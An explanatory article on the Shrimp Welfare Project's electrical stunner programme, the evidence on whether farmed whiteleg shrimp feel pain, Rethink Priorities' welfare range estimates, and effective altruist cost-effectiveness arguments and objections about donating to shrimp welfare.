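# Shrimp welfare in effective altruism and its use as mockery of AI safety

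## What the Shrimp Welfare Project does

The Shrimp Welfare Project is a British charity, founded in 2021, that works only on the welfare of farmed shrimp. It spends most of its money on machines that pass an electric current through shrimp before slaughter, which should leave them unconscious when they die. Animal Charity Evaluators, an organisation that reviews animal charities for donors, has recommended it four years running, according to the Shrimp Welfare Project's news page. The charity is also a common subject of jokes about effective altruists, who fund it. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025), the review behind the latest recommendation, mentions "jokes and memes about shrimp welfare" when discussing the charity's risks.

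Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. Its members usually choose a cause area, such as global health, animal welfare or the risks of AI, before they compare charities. They ask how large a problem is (scale), how little money and effort already go to it (neglectedness), and how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability). The formal version multiplies three quantities: the good done by solving one per cent of the problem (scale), the percentage of the problem solved by a one per cent increase in resources (tractability), and the percentage increase in resources from one more dollar (neglectedness). The result is the good done per extra dollar. The formula doesn't include how appealing the beneficiaries are, so a method that many people first met in arguments for malaria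 nets can also favour helping shrimp.

### Shrimp farming

The argument from scale starts with the number of shrimp farmed. The main farmed species is the whiteleg shrimp, *Penaeus vannamei*, and farms produced about 7.7 million tonnes of it in 2024, 49 times as much as in 2000. *Towards ‘humane’ shrimp slaughter* cites an estimate of 440 billion animals harvested a year, with 230 billion alive on farms at any moment. Other estimates go as high as 500 billion. All of these are converted from weight, because the industry does not count individual shrimp. They also leave out the many shrimp that die in the ponds before harvest from disease, predators or bad water.

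Hatchery workers cut, crush, burn or tie off one or both eyestalks of breeding females to make them spawn sooner, a practice called eyestalk ablation. Every farmed shrimp that survives to harvest is slaughtered. Workers typically crowd the shrimp together and pump or net them into a slurry of ice and water, a method that Aqua Culture Asia Pacific's *Improving shrimp welfare with electrical stunners in Southeast Asia* calls "chill kill". On other farms, they leave the shrimp to suffocate in the open air, which can take many minutes and potentially hours, according to SWP's Krzysztof Wojtas in SeafoodSource's *UK nonprofit ensuring viability of shrimp welfare commitments through electrical stunner agreements*.

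### How the charity began, and who runs it

Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, published a profile of invertebrate welfare as a possible cause area in 2019. Charity Entrepreneurship, which selects ideas for charities and recruits people to start them, then took up shrimp welfare. Two participants in its 2021 programme, Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla and Aaron Boddy, launched SWP that September. Their seed grant was $100,000, according to the EA Forum's *Shrimp Welfare Project* entry. Jiménez Zorrilla had spent about 15 years in investment banking and private equity. Boddy had been an analyst in Britain's National Health Service, held a doctorate in artificial intelligence, and had helped with a survey of projects to build human-level AI.

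Accounts differ on when Jiménez Zorrilla left. *Why I Left Finance to Start a Shrimp Charity* (Veit and Jimenez Zorrilla, 2026) gives the year as 2024. Walter Veit, the interviewer, is a philosopher who discloses that the Shrimp Welfare Project (SWP) paid for time off teaching so that he could write a book on shrimp. SWP's *Our Team* page lists Jiménez Zorrilla as chief executive until May 2024 and then as chairman of the board. The register entry that accompanies SWP's *Trustee Annual Report* still lists him as a trustee, alongside accounts that run to March 2025. He therefore seems to have left the job in 2024 but stayed on the board for longer. Wojtas, who has a doctorate in fish welfare, is now chief executive, although SeafoodSource still called him chief programmes officer earlier in 2026.

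### The stunner programme

The founders first planned to work directly with farmers. They changed course when they realised that shrimp, unlike much farmed fish, are mostly exported from poorer countries to richer ones, where a few supermarkets can set terms for many farms. The resulting programme, the Humane Slaughter Initiative, now accounts for about three quarters of SWP's spending, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Theory of Change Table* (2025).

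SWP buys stunners, at about $55,000 each, for producers that sign an agreement to stun at least 120 million shrimp a year. It buys them from two makers: Ace Aquatec, whose machine stuns shrimp in water, and Optimar, whose machine carries them along an electrified conveyor under metal "fingers" that complete the circuit. The producer pays for shipping and set-up, as Jiménez Zorrilla says in Global Seafood Alliance's *UK-based Shrimp Welfare Project believes humane slaughter will play a large role*. SWP's staff attend the installation, train the workers and help them manage the ice slurry that has to follow the shock. SWP also presses retailers to require stunning from their suppliers.

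The claim that roughly 2,000 shrimp are helped per dollar per year comes from dividing 120 million shrimp by $55,000, the price of the machine alone, which gives about 2,180. The more commonly quoted figure of 1,500 uses the full cost of $80,000 for each minimum-sized agreement. Shrimp Welfare Project's *(Shr)Impact* gives the latest estimate for the charity's overall spending, 1,400, with a range from 950 to 1,900. A hostile essay, *Contra Shrimp Welfare*, puts the cost at $70,000 to buy a stunner and $50,000 to distribute it, which would still give 1,000 shrimp per dollar at the minimum volume, about half the figure based on the machine's price alone.

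The number of shrimp affected is less certain. In April 2025 SWP projected 3.3 billion shrimp a year from 17 agreed stunners, of which fewer than 40% were in place. ACE counted eight in place later that year. By the second half of 2026 SWP had 37 agreements in nine countries, covering 89,773 tonnes or about 6.4 billion shrimp a year, and had installed 22 machines expected to stun 4.1 billion a year. The agreements cover a little over 1% of the world's whiteleg harvest by weight. SWP also has a third measure, "verified use", for volumes where monitoring data show when and how workers used the machine, but it has published no total for it. In the discussion of *Two years of Shrimp Welfare Project*, SWP staff explained that they had not discounted their early estimates for producers who fail to follow through, because they had no good basis for guessing how many would.

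The number of shrimp also depends on their size. SWP's totals imply an average weight of about 14 grams, but shrimp weighed 25 to 30 grams on the Vietnamese farm that hosted an early stunning trial. At that weight, the same tonnage would contain about half as many shrimp.

Pressure on retailers has quickly produced promises of change. In mid-2024 no major British supermarket had a firm timetable for stunning, according to Aquaculture Magazine. Four made commitments that year, four in 2025 and the last three in 2026. The last was Aldi Süd, which committed to end eyestalk ablation by 2030 and use electrical stunning "or similar methods" by 2035 in all its markets, according to Global Seafood Alliance's *All 11 major UK supermarkets have set higher standards for shrimp welfare*. SWP now counts 17 retailers with shrimp policies, including chains in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and does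 not claim sole credit for the policies.

ACE found that only one producer had signed up without a retailer demanding it. This supports the strategy but complicates the per-dollar figure. A producer whose customers insist on stunning might eventually have bought a $55,000 machine without help, in which case SWP's grant only made the purchase happen sooner. Producers may also have their own reasons to use stunning. The head of Seajoy, a large Central American firm running two of the machines, told SeafoodSource that stunning had improved texture and shelf life.

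### Budget and evaluation

SWP is small and has been raising money faster than it spends it. The Charity Commission's *Financial history SHRIMP WELFARE PROJECT LTD* lists the British charity's income for the year to March 2025 as £2.24 million and its spending as £593,000. ACE judged that SWP could use $3.6 million a year in 2026 and 2027. SWP aims to reach more than 100 billion shrimp a year by 2030, perhaps by converting the whole industry of one large exporting country.

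ACE's reviewers were "strongly convinced" that the charity's programmes help shrimp, and they estimated that the stunner programme spares 10,000 shrimp a worse death per dollar. Unlike the figure of 1,400, this is not an annual rate, and several years of use per machine would probably explain most of the difference. ACE also scores programmes in "suffering-adjusted days" averted. It estimated 48 per dollar for the stunners and 729 for a much smaller pilot in India, in which SWP removes sludge from ponds if the farmer agrees to stock fewer shrimp. A higher figure for the pilot makes sense because stunning changes an animal's last minutes, whereas cleaner water could improve most of its life. But the evidence for the pilot is thinner, and ACE notes that the lower stocking density might account for the improvement by itself. This uncertainty may be why the reviewers gave their cost-effectiveness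 estimates only moderate weight.

### Does stunning work?

If shrimp feel pain, the programme's benefit to them depends on whether stunning makes them insensible or only unable to move.

When the first producers signed up, the only experiment on electric shock in whiteleg shrimp was a 2018 study that measured heart rate in groups of six to eight animals. In the widely read post *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, matthes (2026) criticizes this history and argues that nobody can say with confidence, on the available data, whether stunning helps or harms. A former donor to animal charities, matthes now works on a rival way of killing shrimp by electricity.

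Somerville, Ellis and colleagues (2026) later ran a better experiment, reported in *Behavioural and neurological profiles after electrical stunning and cold shock*. They put electrodes into the brains of shrimp and counted an animal as insensible once its brain activity fell below 10% of its earlier level. The groups were tiny, but the differences between them were large.

| Treatment | Shrimp | Fell below 10% of earlier brain activity |
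|---|---|---|
| Ice slurry alone, −2.5 °C | 5 | All, within 4 minutes |
| Ice slurry alone, 0 °C | 5 | All, within 9 minutes |
| Ice slurry alone, 2.5 to 5 °C | 5 | Four, after 28 minutes |
| Weak stun (2–2.5 V/cm, 5 seconds), then slurry at 0 °C | 6 | Three, within 30 minutes |
| Strong stun (2.5–3 V/cm, 20 seconds), then slurry at 0 °C | 4 | All, within about 3 minutes |

How much stunning helps depends on how cold the ice slurry would otherwise be. matthes takes very cold slurry as the alternative and finds little benefit in adding a shock. Wojtas, replying for SWP, objects that farms in the tropics cannot hold thousands of kilograms of shrimp at −2.5 °C, and that even 2.5 to 5 °C would be good by commercial standards. His argument seems stronger. Ice also doesn't need to be as effective after a shock, since it only has to stop the animals from waking.

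The weak stun is more worrying because it may paralyse shrimp that can still feel, while an observer on a farm would think it had worked. Six further shrimp received a weak stun without being put on ice afterwards. They lay still for minutes, but their brain activity returned to normal within about 20 seconds. Wojtas describes the Stirling result as a spike in brain activity and then a drop, probably a kind of seizure followed by unconsciousness. That description does not fit these six shrimp, and Blary and colleagues note that the experimenters declined to call the spike a seizure.

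Somerville and colleagues propose a practical test, which treats a stunned shrimp as insensible if it does not flip its tail on touching the ice. Blary and colleagues doubt this test because even severed abdomens flexed when put in ice in the 2018 study. The flip may therefore be a reflex that never involves the brain, and a shock could suppress the reflex without ending sensation. No one has shown that the 10% threshold marks a loss of consciousness in this species either. Blary and colleagues conclude that current evidence cannot confirm that any slaughter method, including ice slurry, is humane for these shrimp. SWP's own review, *Assessing Humane Stunning Methods for Shrimp*, is more favourable, concluding that stunning has greater potential than chilling, though the right electrical settings remain uncertain.

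Published tests under commercial conditions used the shrimp's movement to assess stunning. In a trial of 50-kilogram samples in Vietnam for the supermarket Tesco and its supplier, stunning worked on more than 97% of shrimp, and on all of them once they were in ice. Ace Aquatec tested its machine in Thailand and saw no coordinated movement in the 20 seconds after the shock, but between 7% and 12.5% of the shrimp then left in air partly recovered within 15 minutes. In April 2026 the Stirling researchers visited an Indian farm and concluded that a shock stuns shrimp quickly, that ice alone does not, and that shrimp should be put in ice after the shock.

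These results make it likely that the machines stop shrimp from struggling, but it is unclear whether their stun is closer to the strong one or the weak one. The Stirling experiment stunned shrimp in water, while Optimar's machine stuns them out of water, and Ace Aquatec's report omits the voltages tested. ACE judged the risk that stunning increases suffering to be small, but it published its review before the brain recordings came out. Wojtas accepts that a badly delivered stun can be worse than none, as with cattle, and relies on training and monitoring to prevent bad stuns. SWP has thousands of photographs and videos from harvests, but he writes that it cannot share most of them because its industry partners compete with one another and guard their trade secrets.

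## Whether shrimp feel pain, and how much it counts

The argument about stunners assumes that shrimp have sensations. Animals can detect and react to damage, a process biologists call nociception, without necessarily feeling anything. Nerve cells called nociceptors respond to heat, pressure or chemicals that could injure tissue, and the animal pulls away, often by reflex. Pain is the unpleasant experience that comes with nociception in humans and probably in many other animals.

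A shrimp that flicks its tail when something burns it may be showing only a reflex. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, explain the usual view that reflexes stop the damage, while pain changes behaviour for longer so that the animal avoids further harm and recovers. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that is too prolonged or too flexible to be a reflex, such as tending an injured spot, putting up with a shock to keep something the animal values, learning to avoid the place where it was hurt, or seeking out a painkiller. Such behaviour is evidence of pain but can't prove it, because an unfeeling system could in principle do the same things.

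### Experiments on prawns and shrimp

In 2008 Stuart Barr and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast published the first experiment designed to look for pain in decapods, the order of crustaceans that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimp. They brushed one antenna of each of 144 glass prawns (*Palaemon elegans*) with either seawater or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, and watched the animals for five minutes. Then they applied acetic acid, caustic soda or seawater to the same antenna, or pinched it with forceps. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (Elwood 2025) reports that the acid and caustic soda made prawns flick their tails at once, and that the prawns then groomed the treated antenna and rubbed it against the side of the tank. Prawns that had received benzocaine did less grooming and rubbing.

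The anaesthetic makes this harder to interpret. Benzocaine alone made 37 of 72 prawns flick their tails, while none of the 72 brushed with seawater did, so it seems to sting before it numbs. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) points out that the prawns may have reacted less later because they were tired. Benzocaine also did not significantly reduce rubbing after a pinch, according to *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*. A local anaesthetic blocks signals from the nerves, which should weaken the response whether or not the prawn feels anything. The grooming is better evidence, since the prawn has to locate the irritation and keep returning to it.

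Puri and Faulkes (2010), in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, looked for the same behaviour in red swamp crayfish, grass shrimp and white shrimp. They swabbed one antenna with caustic soda or hydrochloric acid and filmed each animal for ten minutes. For the crayfish and white shrimp, they raised the concentration to six moles per litre because weaker solutions had produced no visible response. None of the animals groomed the treated antenna. The researchers also recorded from nerves in severed crayfish antennae and found no cells that reliably responded to acid or alkali.

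The white shrimp (*Litopenaeus setiferus*) is a close relative of the farmed whiteleg shrimp, so this failure is more relevant to farming than the Belfast result. Puri and Faulkes suggested that extreme acidity may be so rare in water that these animals have no response to it, and that mechanical damage or heat might be better stimuli to test. They did not conclude that crustaceans feel no pain.

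Elwood, who worked on the 2008 experiment, objects that Puri and Faulkes tested only 17 to 24 animals at a time, used the wrong statistical test and replaced acetic acid with hydrochloric acid. These criticisms don't explain very well why Puri and Faulkes saw no grooming at all. Both teams also used caustic soda, and a small sample is less likely to hide a large effect than a small one. Barr and Elwood later found a very large effect in glass prawns with only 18 animals per group. A difference between species seems at least as likely an explanation as a flaw in the statistics.

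In that later paper, Barr and Elwood applied caustic soda to one eyestalk instead of an antenna. The prawns picked at the treated eyestalk with their claws, sometimes using both at once with different movements. Benzocaine reduced this a little, but it also made 32 of 36 prawns flick their tails when first applied. Barr and Elwood published the experiment in response to complaints that nobody had replicated the 2008 findings. It only partly answers those complaints, because it comes from the same laboratory, used the same species, and took place in 2006 and 2007, before the 2008 findings were published.

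The most direct evidence in whiteleg shrimp comes from eyestalk ablation. In 2004 Taylor and colleagues put lidocaine, another local anaesthetic, on the eyestalks of some females before cutting them. Afterwards, these shrimp swam much less erratically and spiralled less than shrimp given no anaesthetic. Losing an eyestalk, which carries the eye and contains part of the brain, could make a shrimp swim in circles without any pain, but it can't explain this difference because both groups had the same injury. The lidocaine may have reduced their pain, or it may simply have made them less responsive.

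In 2012 Diarte-Plata and colleagues did a similar experiment on *Macrobrachium americanum*, a different kind of shrimp. Most of the animals rubbed the wound when it was left open, but very few did when it was covered. Lidocaine reduced their tail flicking. Nobody has reported this wound-rubbing in whiteleg shrimp.

### Why the species matters

Glass prawns and *Macrobrachium* are caridean shrimps, while the whiteleg shrimp is a penaeid. The two groups look alike, but carideans are more closely related to crabs and lobsters than to penaeids. Most of the better evidence for pain in decapods comes from crabs.

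Appel and Elwood, for instance, gave electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. Crabs in a preferred type of shell stayed until the shock reached 17.7 volts on average, compared with 15.0 volts for crabs in a less attractive type. The crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the value of the shell. Birch and colleagues note that the difference would not be statistically significant under the usual two-sided test (p = 0.093). They find the statistics of a later experiment more convincing. In that experiment, crabs were more likely to stay in their shells when they could smell a predator, but a strong smell of food had the same effect, so it is unclear what the crabs were weighing.

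Newer work on shore crabs has strengthened the case for nociception. *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* (2024) reports recordings of the crabs' nervous systems responding to both pressure and acetic acid. Elwood describes a 2024 experiment in which shore crabs were more likely to enter a shelter where they had received shocks if the light outside was bright and the shocks had been weak. A reflex could not easily explain this, because the crabs had to remember the shocks. However, morphine made shore crabs move less without reducing their reactions to injected acid, and Elwood now thinks the pain relief reported in earlier crab studies was only sluggishness.

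### The London School of Economics review

Birch and colleagues did their review at the London School of Economics to advise the British government on animal welfare law. They drew on more than 300 studies, chose eight criteria for sentience, and graded their confidence that each group of animals meets each criterion.

| Criterion | True crabs | Caridean shrimps | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
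| Nociceptors | High | High | High |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Nerve pathways from nociceptors to those regions | Low | Low | Low |
| Responses to harm that drugs such as anaesthetics can change | Very high | Medium | Medium |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Low | Low | Low |
| Flexible protection of an injured spot | Very high | Medium | Low |
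| Learning to associate harm with a cue or action | High | Low | Low |
| Seeking out painkillers when injured | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Under their scheme, high or very high confidence on three criteria amounts to "substantial" evidence of sentience, five to "strong" and seven to "very strong". True crabs reach that confidence on five criteria. Caridean shrimps reach it on only two, although the review's conclusion lists them among the groups with substantial evidence. Penaeids reach it on one, based mainly on genes found in crabs, lobsters and crayfish and on nociceptors found in insects. A low grade means that there is little evidence either way, and Birch and colleagues write that researchers have barely studied penaeids.

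They nevertheless recommended that the law treat all decapods as sentient. They acknowledged "very little evidence of sentience at present in penaeid shrimps", but thought that protecting caridean shrimps and not penaeids would confuse people. They also argued that British law already protects all vertebrates based on research on a few laboratory species. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 followed their recommendation. Elwood points out that the Act has not changed which treatments of decapods are legal. The Act covers whiteleg shrimp, which are penaeids, to keep the category workable, so their inclusion does not add to the scientific evidence about them.

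### Velzeboer's objection and Fischer's reply

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch distinguished more sharply between groups of decapods. Many decapods have well-developed hemiellipsoid bodies, brain structures involved in learning and memory, but in whiteleg shrimp these are tiny and poorly differentiated. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, so Birch reasons that evolution may have shrunk a structure that no longer did much. He treats crabs, lobsters and caridean shrimp as "sentience candidates", for which the evidence justifies precautions. He classes penaeid shrimp, which include whiteleg shrimp, as a priority for investigation, alongside worms and insect larvae.

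Rob Velzeboer, whose master's dissertation Birch supervised, has used this to argue that effective altruists are too confident about shrimp. He argues that the existing evidence on penaeids is discouraging on two points, their brain structures and the absence of grooming. Advocates often fill the remaining gaps with findings from crabs and lobsters, an inference he considers shaky because those decapods are only distantly related to penaeids.

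Velzeboer also argues that the case for precaution would cover insects. Birch and colleagues applied the same eight criteria to insects and had high or very high confidence that flies and mosquitoes met six of them. Agriculture kills at least hundreds of trillions of insects a year, so anyone who helps shrimp because they are numerous and might be sentient seems to have a stronger reason to help insects. Velzeboer would put most money into animals whose severe suffering is well established, such as chickens, and a smaller, exploratory amount into shrimp. He discloses that he has focused on chicken welfare since at least 2017.

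Bob Fischer, a philosopher who works with Rethink Priorities, agrees that the evidence for whiteleg shrimp is thin but thinks Velzeboer reads too much into it. Small brain structures can work well, and the size of the hemiellipsoid bodies may depend on how much an animal relies on smell. Biologists once thought that comparable structures in insects handled only smell, but later found that they combine several senses. Fischer also gives little weight to the lack of grooming, since a shrimp that ignores acid may still react to being cut. He thinks related species are a reasonable guide where direct studies are lacking, unless there is good reason to believe that penaeids lost an ability the others kept.

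Fischer seems right that brain anatomy can't settle much here. The insect evidence also supports his view more than Velzeboer allows. If both flies and crabs feel pain, they may have inherited the capacity from a common ancestor, which would also be an ancestor of penaeids. But pain could have evolved more than once, and Velzeboer is right that this remains an inference. *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)* (2025) still describes these animals' capacity for pain, fear and distress as undetermined. Experiments on trade-offs or avoidance learning in whiteleg shrimp would be more informative than further arguments based on crabs.

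### How much a shrimp's pain might count

Even if shrimp feel pain, it might be much fainter than a human's. Fischer's *Welfare Range Estimates* for Rethink Priorities, the best-known attempt to quantify this, covers 11 farmed species. He later edited a book on the subject, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience at a given time, as a fraction of the same difference in humans. If pleasure and pain are symmetrical, the worst experience of an animal with a range of 0.1 is about a tenth as intense as a human's worst.

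Nobody can measure this intensity directly, so the researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings might mark things as good or bad, let an animal compare options on one scale, or help it learn. They then listed more than 90 traits that could indicate such abilities and searched the literature for evidence of each trait in each species. One trait was reversal learning, in which an animal drops a response that used to bring a reward and switches to another. The researchers built several models that estimate a welfare range from the traits, and ran simulations to produce a spread of results.

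Some animals can see a light flickering at speeds where humans see a steady glow, which may mean that they experience more in each second. The researchers adjusted their results for this possibility, giving it partial weight, and then for the probability that each species is sentient at all.

| Species | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
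| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |

The median for shrimp is about 1/32 of the human range and a tenth of the chicken's. The interval runs from zero, which reflects the chance that shrimp feel nothing, to more than the human range. The upper end comes largely from a model in which simpler animals suffer more intensely because they cannot put their pain in context. Shrimp have a higher 95th percentile than pigs despite a much lower median because the models differ on whether a simpler mind means less pain or more. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers "placeholders".

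The width of the distribution also matters to anyone who multiplies the median by a number of shrimp. Calculating an expected value requires the mean, which a few very high results can raise. At least 5% of the distribution lies at or above 1.149 and another 45% at or above 0.031, so the mean is at least 0.05 × 1.149 + 0.45 × 0.031, or about 0.071, more than twice the median. About four fifths of that minimum comes from the top 5% of results, which many people would find the least believable.

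The probability of sentience is another weak point. The researchers borrowed their starting estimate for shrimp, which averages about 43%, from crabs, although the direct evidence for crabs is much stronger. Putting the probability for whiteleg shrimp at 10% would cut the mean to roughly a quarter of its value. Rethink Priorities invites readers to adjust the probability in this way, but sees no good argument for going below 1%.

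### Disputed assumptions

The estimates assume that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Many people reject the first assumption because they also value freedom, achievement or life itself. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting it would reduce the figures for animals by about two thirds and not much more, since pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most other theories too. A commenter argued that the reduction could be larger for someone who gives these other goods a lot of weight and thinks animals can't have them. People who reject the second assumption might give human welfare extra weight. Fischer thinks this view is very hard to defend but accepts that anyone who holds it could reasonably discount the estimates.

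Nuño Sempere, another commenter, used the estimates as evidence to update his prior view of how much animals matter. Fischer replied that such priors usually describe how much people care about an animal, not how intensely it can feel. The distinction is fair, but it also means that a welfare range alone doesn't settle how much a shrimp should count.

Inferring how intensely an animal feels from these traits is harder to defend. Fischer argues that humans may differ from other animals mainly in having a greater variety of feelings, and that this variety probably doesn't matter if only pleasure and pain count. But many of the traits on the list, such as complex learning and decision-making, seem to indicate how varied or sophisticated a mind is. It isn't obvious why an animal with more of these traits should feel a burn more intensely.

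The scoring is also crude. It records most traits as present or absent, so an animal that learns slowly can get the same credit as one that learns quickly. Rethink Priorities counts missing data against an animal, which penalises species that few people have studied. Bees score higher than salmon (0.071 to 0.056), which Rethink Priorities' own researchers find implausible. On the other hand, the literature contains few reports of animals lacking a trait, perhaps because researchers rarely look for traits they don't expect to find. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify a discount of 25% to 50%, but not 90%.

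Critics who argue for a much lower figure for shrimp often cite neuron counts. Rethink Priorities gives these counts only a little weight, partly as a compromise with people who favour them. Neurons do many jobs besides producing feelings, so their total number may be a poor measure of how intense those feelings are. Some ways of using neuron counts would also raise the estimates for invertebrates.

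Estimates of a shrimp's welfare range depend heavily on the method used. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human. If welfare ranges were proportional to the number of neurons, the shrimp's would be 0.000001, about 31,000 times lower than the published median. If they were proportional to the square root of that number, it would be 0.001, about 31 times lower than the median.

Someone unsure which method is right might average the results. Giving equal weight to 0.000001 and 0.031 produces about 0.0155, which only halves the original figure. To bring the average below 0.001, they would have to be about 97% confident in the proportional method.

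## The argument for giving to shrimp, and the objections

In November 2024 a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, and whose name is Matthew Adelstein, used SWP's figure of 1,500 shrimp per dollar to appeal for donations. Bentham's Bulldog, in *The Best Charity Isn't What You Think*, asks readers to imagine 1,500 shrimp about to suffocate and freeze on ice over 20 minutes. A machine could stun them first, but it is broken, and repairing it costs a dollar. Once repaired, it will stun another 1,500 every year. He thinks that anyone in this position should obviously pay, and that SWP's donors are in it already. His argument runs roughly as follows:

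1. Intense suffering is bad, whoever has it.
2. Shrimp probably suffer intensely when farms kill them.
3. A dollar given to SWP spares very many shrimp this suffering.
4. So people should give the dollar.

He also estimates how much good the dollar does. Multiplying 1,500 shrimp by Rethink Priorities' median of 3.1% gives the equivalent of sparing 46.5 people a painful death every year. With the mean, which he gives as 19%, the figure is 285 people a year, or 2,850 if the machine lasts ten years. He concludes that SWP may be the best charity. This is a much stronger claim than the numbered conclusion, since a dollar can be well spent even if another charity would do more good with it.

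In a later essay he tried to make the case without estimating how much shrimp feel. He imagines someone about to boil 150 lobsters alive, when a penny would repair a machine that could anaesthetise them. Most people would pay the penny, and he argues that lobsters matter no more than shrimp. SWP can stun 150 shrimp for a penny (1,500 a year per dollar, for ten years). He makes the same point about a person who would spend a minute rescuing 100 shrimp suffocating in a bucket. At $15 an hour, that minute is worth 25 cents, which would help nearly 4,000 shrimp through SWP.

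These cases don't require an estimate of the welfare range, but they rely on shrimp being like lobsters. The evidence of sentience is stronger for lobsters, so someone could pay to help lobsters and still give shrimp less weight. They would have to give shrimp much less weight to think a penny was too much.

### Whether simple minds count

Some critics deny that a shrimp's suffering matters at all. *Alleviating shrimp pain is immoral* accepts that pain is bad for the animal that feels it, but argues that shrimp have no moral weight and that the cause takes resources from more valuable ones.

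Bentham's Bulldog answered objections like this a week after his first essay. He argues that a headache is bad because of how it feels, regardless of the sufferer's intelligence. If some people were so cognitively impaired that they could think no better than shrimp but could still feel pain, hurting them would be wrong, so a shrimp's low intelligence doesn't make its pain unimportant. Some people reply that these humans still belong to an intelligent species. He doubts that anyone would stop caring about the pain of the most severely disabled people if they turned out to be an alien species.

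This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks that only intelligent beings' pain matters. It is less effective against critics who doubt that a mind as simple as a shrimp's can feel much pain, because the example stipulates a human with a very simple mind and real pain. It also leaves room for special obligations. A parent can believe that another child's pain is as bad as their own child's and still help their own child first.

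A critic argues in *Contra Shrimp Welfare* that anatomy gives a reason to doubt that shrimp suffer. Suffering in humans depends largely on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and people with damage there can detect pain without suffering from it. Shrimp have no equivalent region, which is some reason to think they don't suffer as humans do. But the critic allows that shrimp could have evolved suffering independently, in which case the missing region would be weak evidence.

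### Large numbers and small probabilities

Bentham's Bulldog thinks shrimp can "almost definitely" suffer, which is more than the evidence on whiteleg shrimp supports. Some of the behaviour he cites comes from other decapods. But his argument doesn't require near-certainty. In his reply to critics, he supposes only a 20% chance that shrimp feel intense pain, and that the 19% figure is ten times too high. At 20,000 shrimp per dollar, his estimate for additional donations, each dollar would still do as much good as making 76 human deaths painless (20,000 × 0.019 × 0.2).

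In *The Shrimp Bet*, Velzeboer objects that raw numbers and optimistic assumptions about sentience shouldn't set moral priorities. People are right to distrust arguments in which a huge payoff makes up for a minute probability, because anyone can win such an argument by imagining a bigger payoff. But a 20% or even a 1% chance isn't minute, and people routinely pay to avoid harms less likely than that.

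The objection is more convincing when applied to how intensely shrimp suffer. Bentham's Bulldog relies on a chance of more than 5% that shrimp suffer more than humans do. Much of the good he attributes to each dollar depends on that chance, but nobody knows how to test the model behind most of it. Insurers, by contrast, can check the chance of a house fire against records.

### Grilo's estimate

Vasco Grilo, a frequent writer on the EA Forum, compared SWP with charities that help people. He used disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy human life. Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project’s Humane Slaughter Initiative*, made this calculation:

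1,500 shrimp per dollar per year × 10 years × 0.0426 DALYs per shrimp = 639 DALYs per dollar

The ten-year figure is his assumption about how much sooner producers start stunning because of SWP. He estimated that the top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator that mainly recommends global health programmes, avert 0.00994 DALYs per dollar, or one DALY per $100 or so. By his estimates, SWP would be about 64,300 times as cost-effective as those charities and 139 times as cost-effective as campaigns for cage-free eggs.

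Grilo got the 0.0426 by multiplying 1.37 years of "practically maximally happy life" by Rethink Priorities' median welfare range of 0.031. For the 1.37 years, he assumed that 95% of the shrimp would otherwise have suffocated in air and 5% would have died in ice slurry. He estimated that each suffocating shrimp would spend 30 minutes in "disabling" pain and about 7.6 minutes in "excruciating" pain. These categories come from the Welfare Footprint Project, which measures animal suffering by how long it lasts at each intensity. He had no data on excruciating pain during suffocation, so he used the ratio of excruciating to disabling pain from Rethink Priorities' estimates for ice slurry.

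He then assumed that an hour of disabling pain cancels out 10 hours of the happy life, while an hour of excruciating pain cancels out 100,000. The half-hour of disabling pain cancels out 5 hours, and the 7.6 minutes of excruciating pain cancel out about 12,600 hours, or 1.44 years. Averaging in the ice slurry and subtracting the brief pain of the stun gives 1.37 years.

Nearly all of the harm, then, comes from the worst few minutes. Grilo first published an estimate of 433 DALYs per dollar, which fell only to 431 when he cut the weight of disabling pain to a tenth. He later raised it to 639 by increasing the share of shrimp assumed to suffocate from 62.5% to 95%. He made that change after Aaron Boddy of SWP told him that farms often dip crates of shrimp in ice for a few seconds and take them out before the cold can kill them. For shrimp that would have died in a properly managed slurry, Grilo's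 estimate is only 31.9 DALYs per dollar.

The weight of 100,000 is a guess based on the trade-offs Grilo would make for himself. At that weight, less than a second of excruciating pain outweighs a day of great happiness. A commenter who had published an earlier analysis of SWP pointed out that Rethink Priorities had once used a weight of 33, and more recently around 600. Grilo replied that, at a weight of 600, a healthy life with almost two and a half minutes of scalding every day would still be worth living, which he doubts. That is a reasonable challenge to the lower weights, but it doesn't show that suffocating shrimp feel anything comparable to scalding. If they felt only the half-hour of disabling pain, the estimate would fall to about 0.27 DALYs per dollar, still 27 times the figure for GiveWell's charities.

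The table shows the results of changing one or more of Grilo's inputs. The welfare range of 0.08 for shrimp comes from Fischer's 2024 book, and 0.001 follows if welfare ranges vary with the square root of the number of neurons. Grilo himself calculated the result for Rethink Priorities' pain weights.

| Inputs | DALYs per dollar | Compared with GiveWell's top charities |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo's estimate | 639 | 64,300 times |
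| Welfare range of 0.08 | 1,650 | 166,000 times |
| One year of stunning, not ten | 64 | 6,400 times |
| Welfare range of 0.001 | 21 | 2,100 times |
| One year and a range of 0.001 | 2.1 | 210 times |
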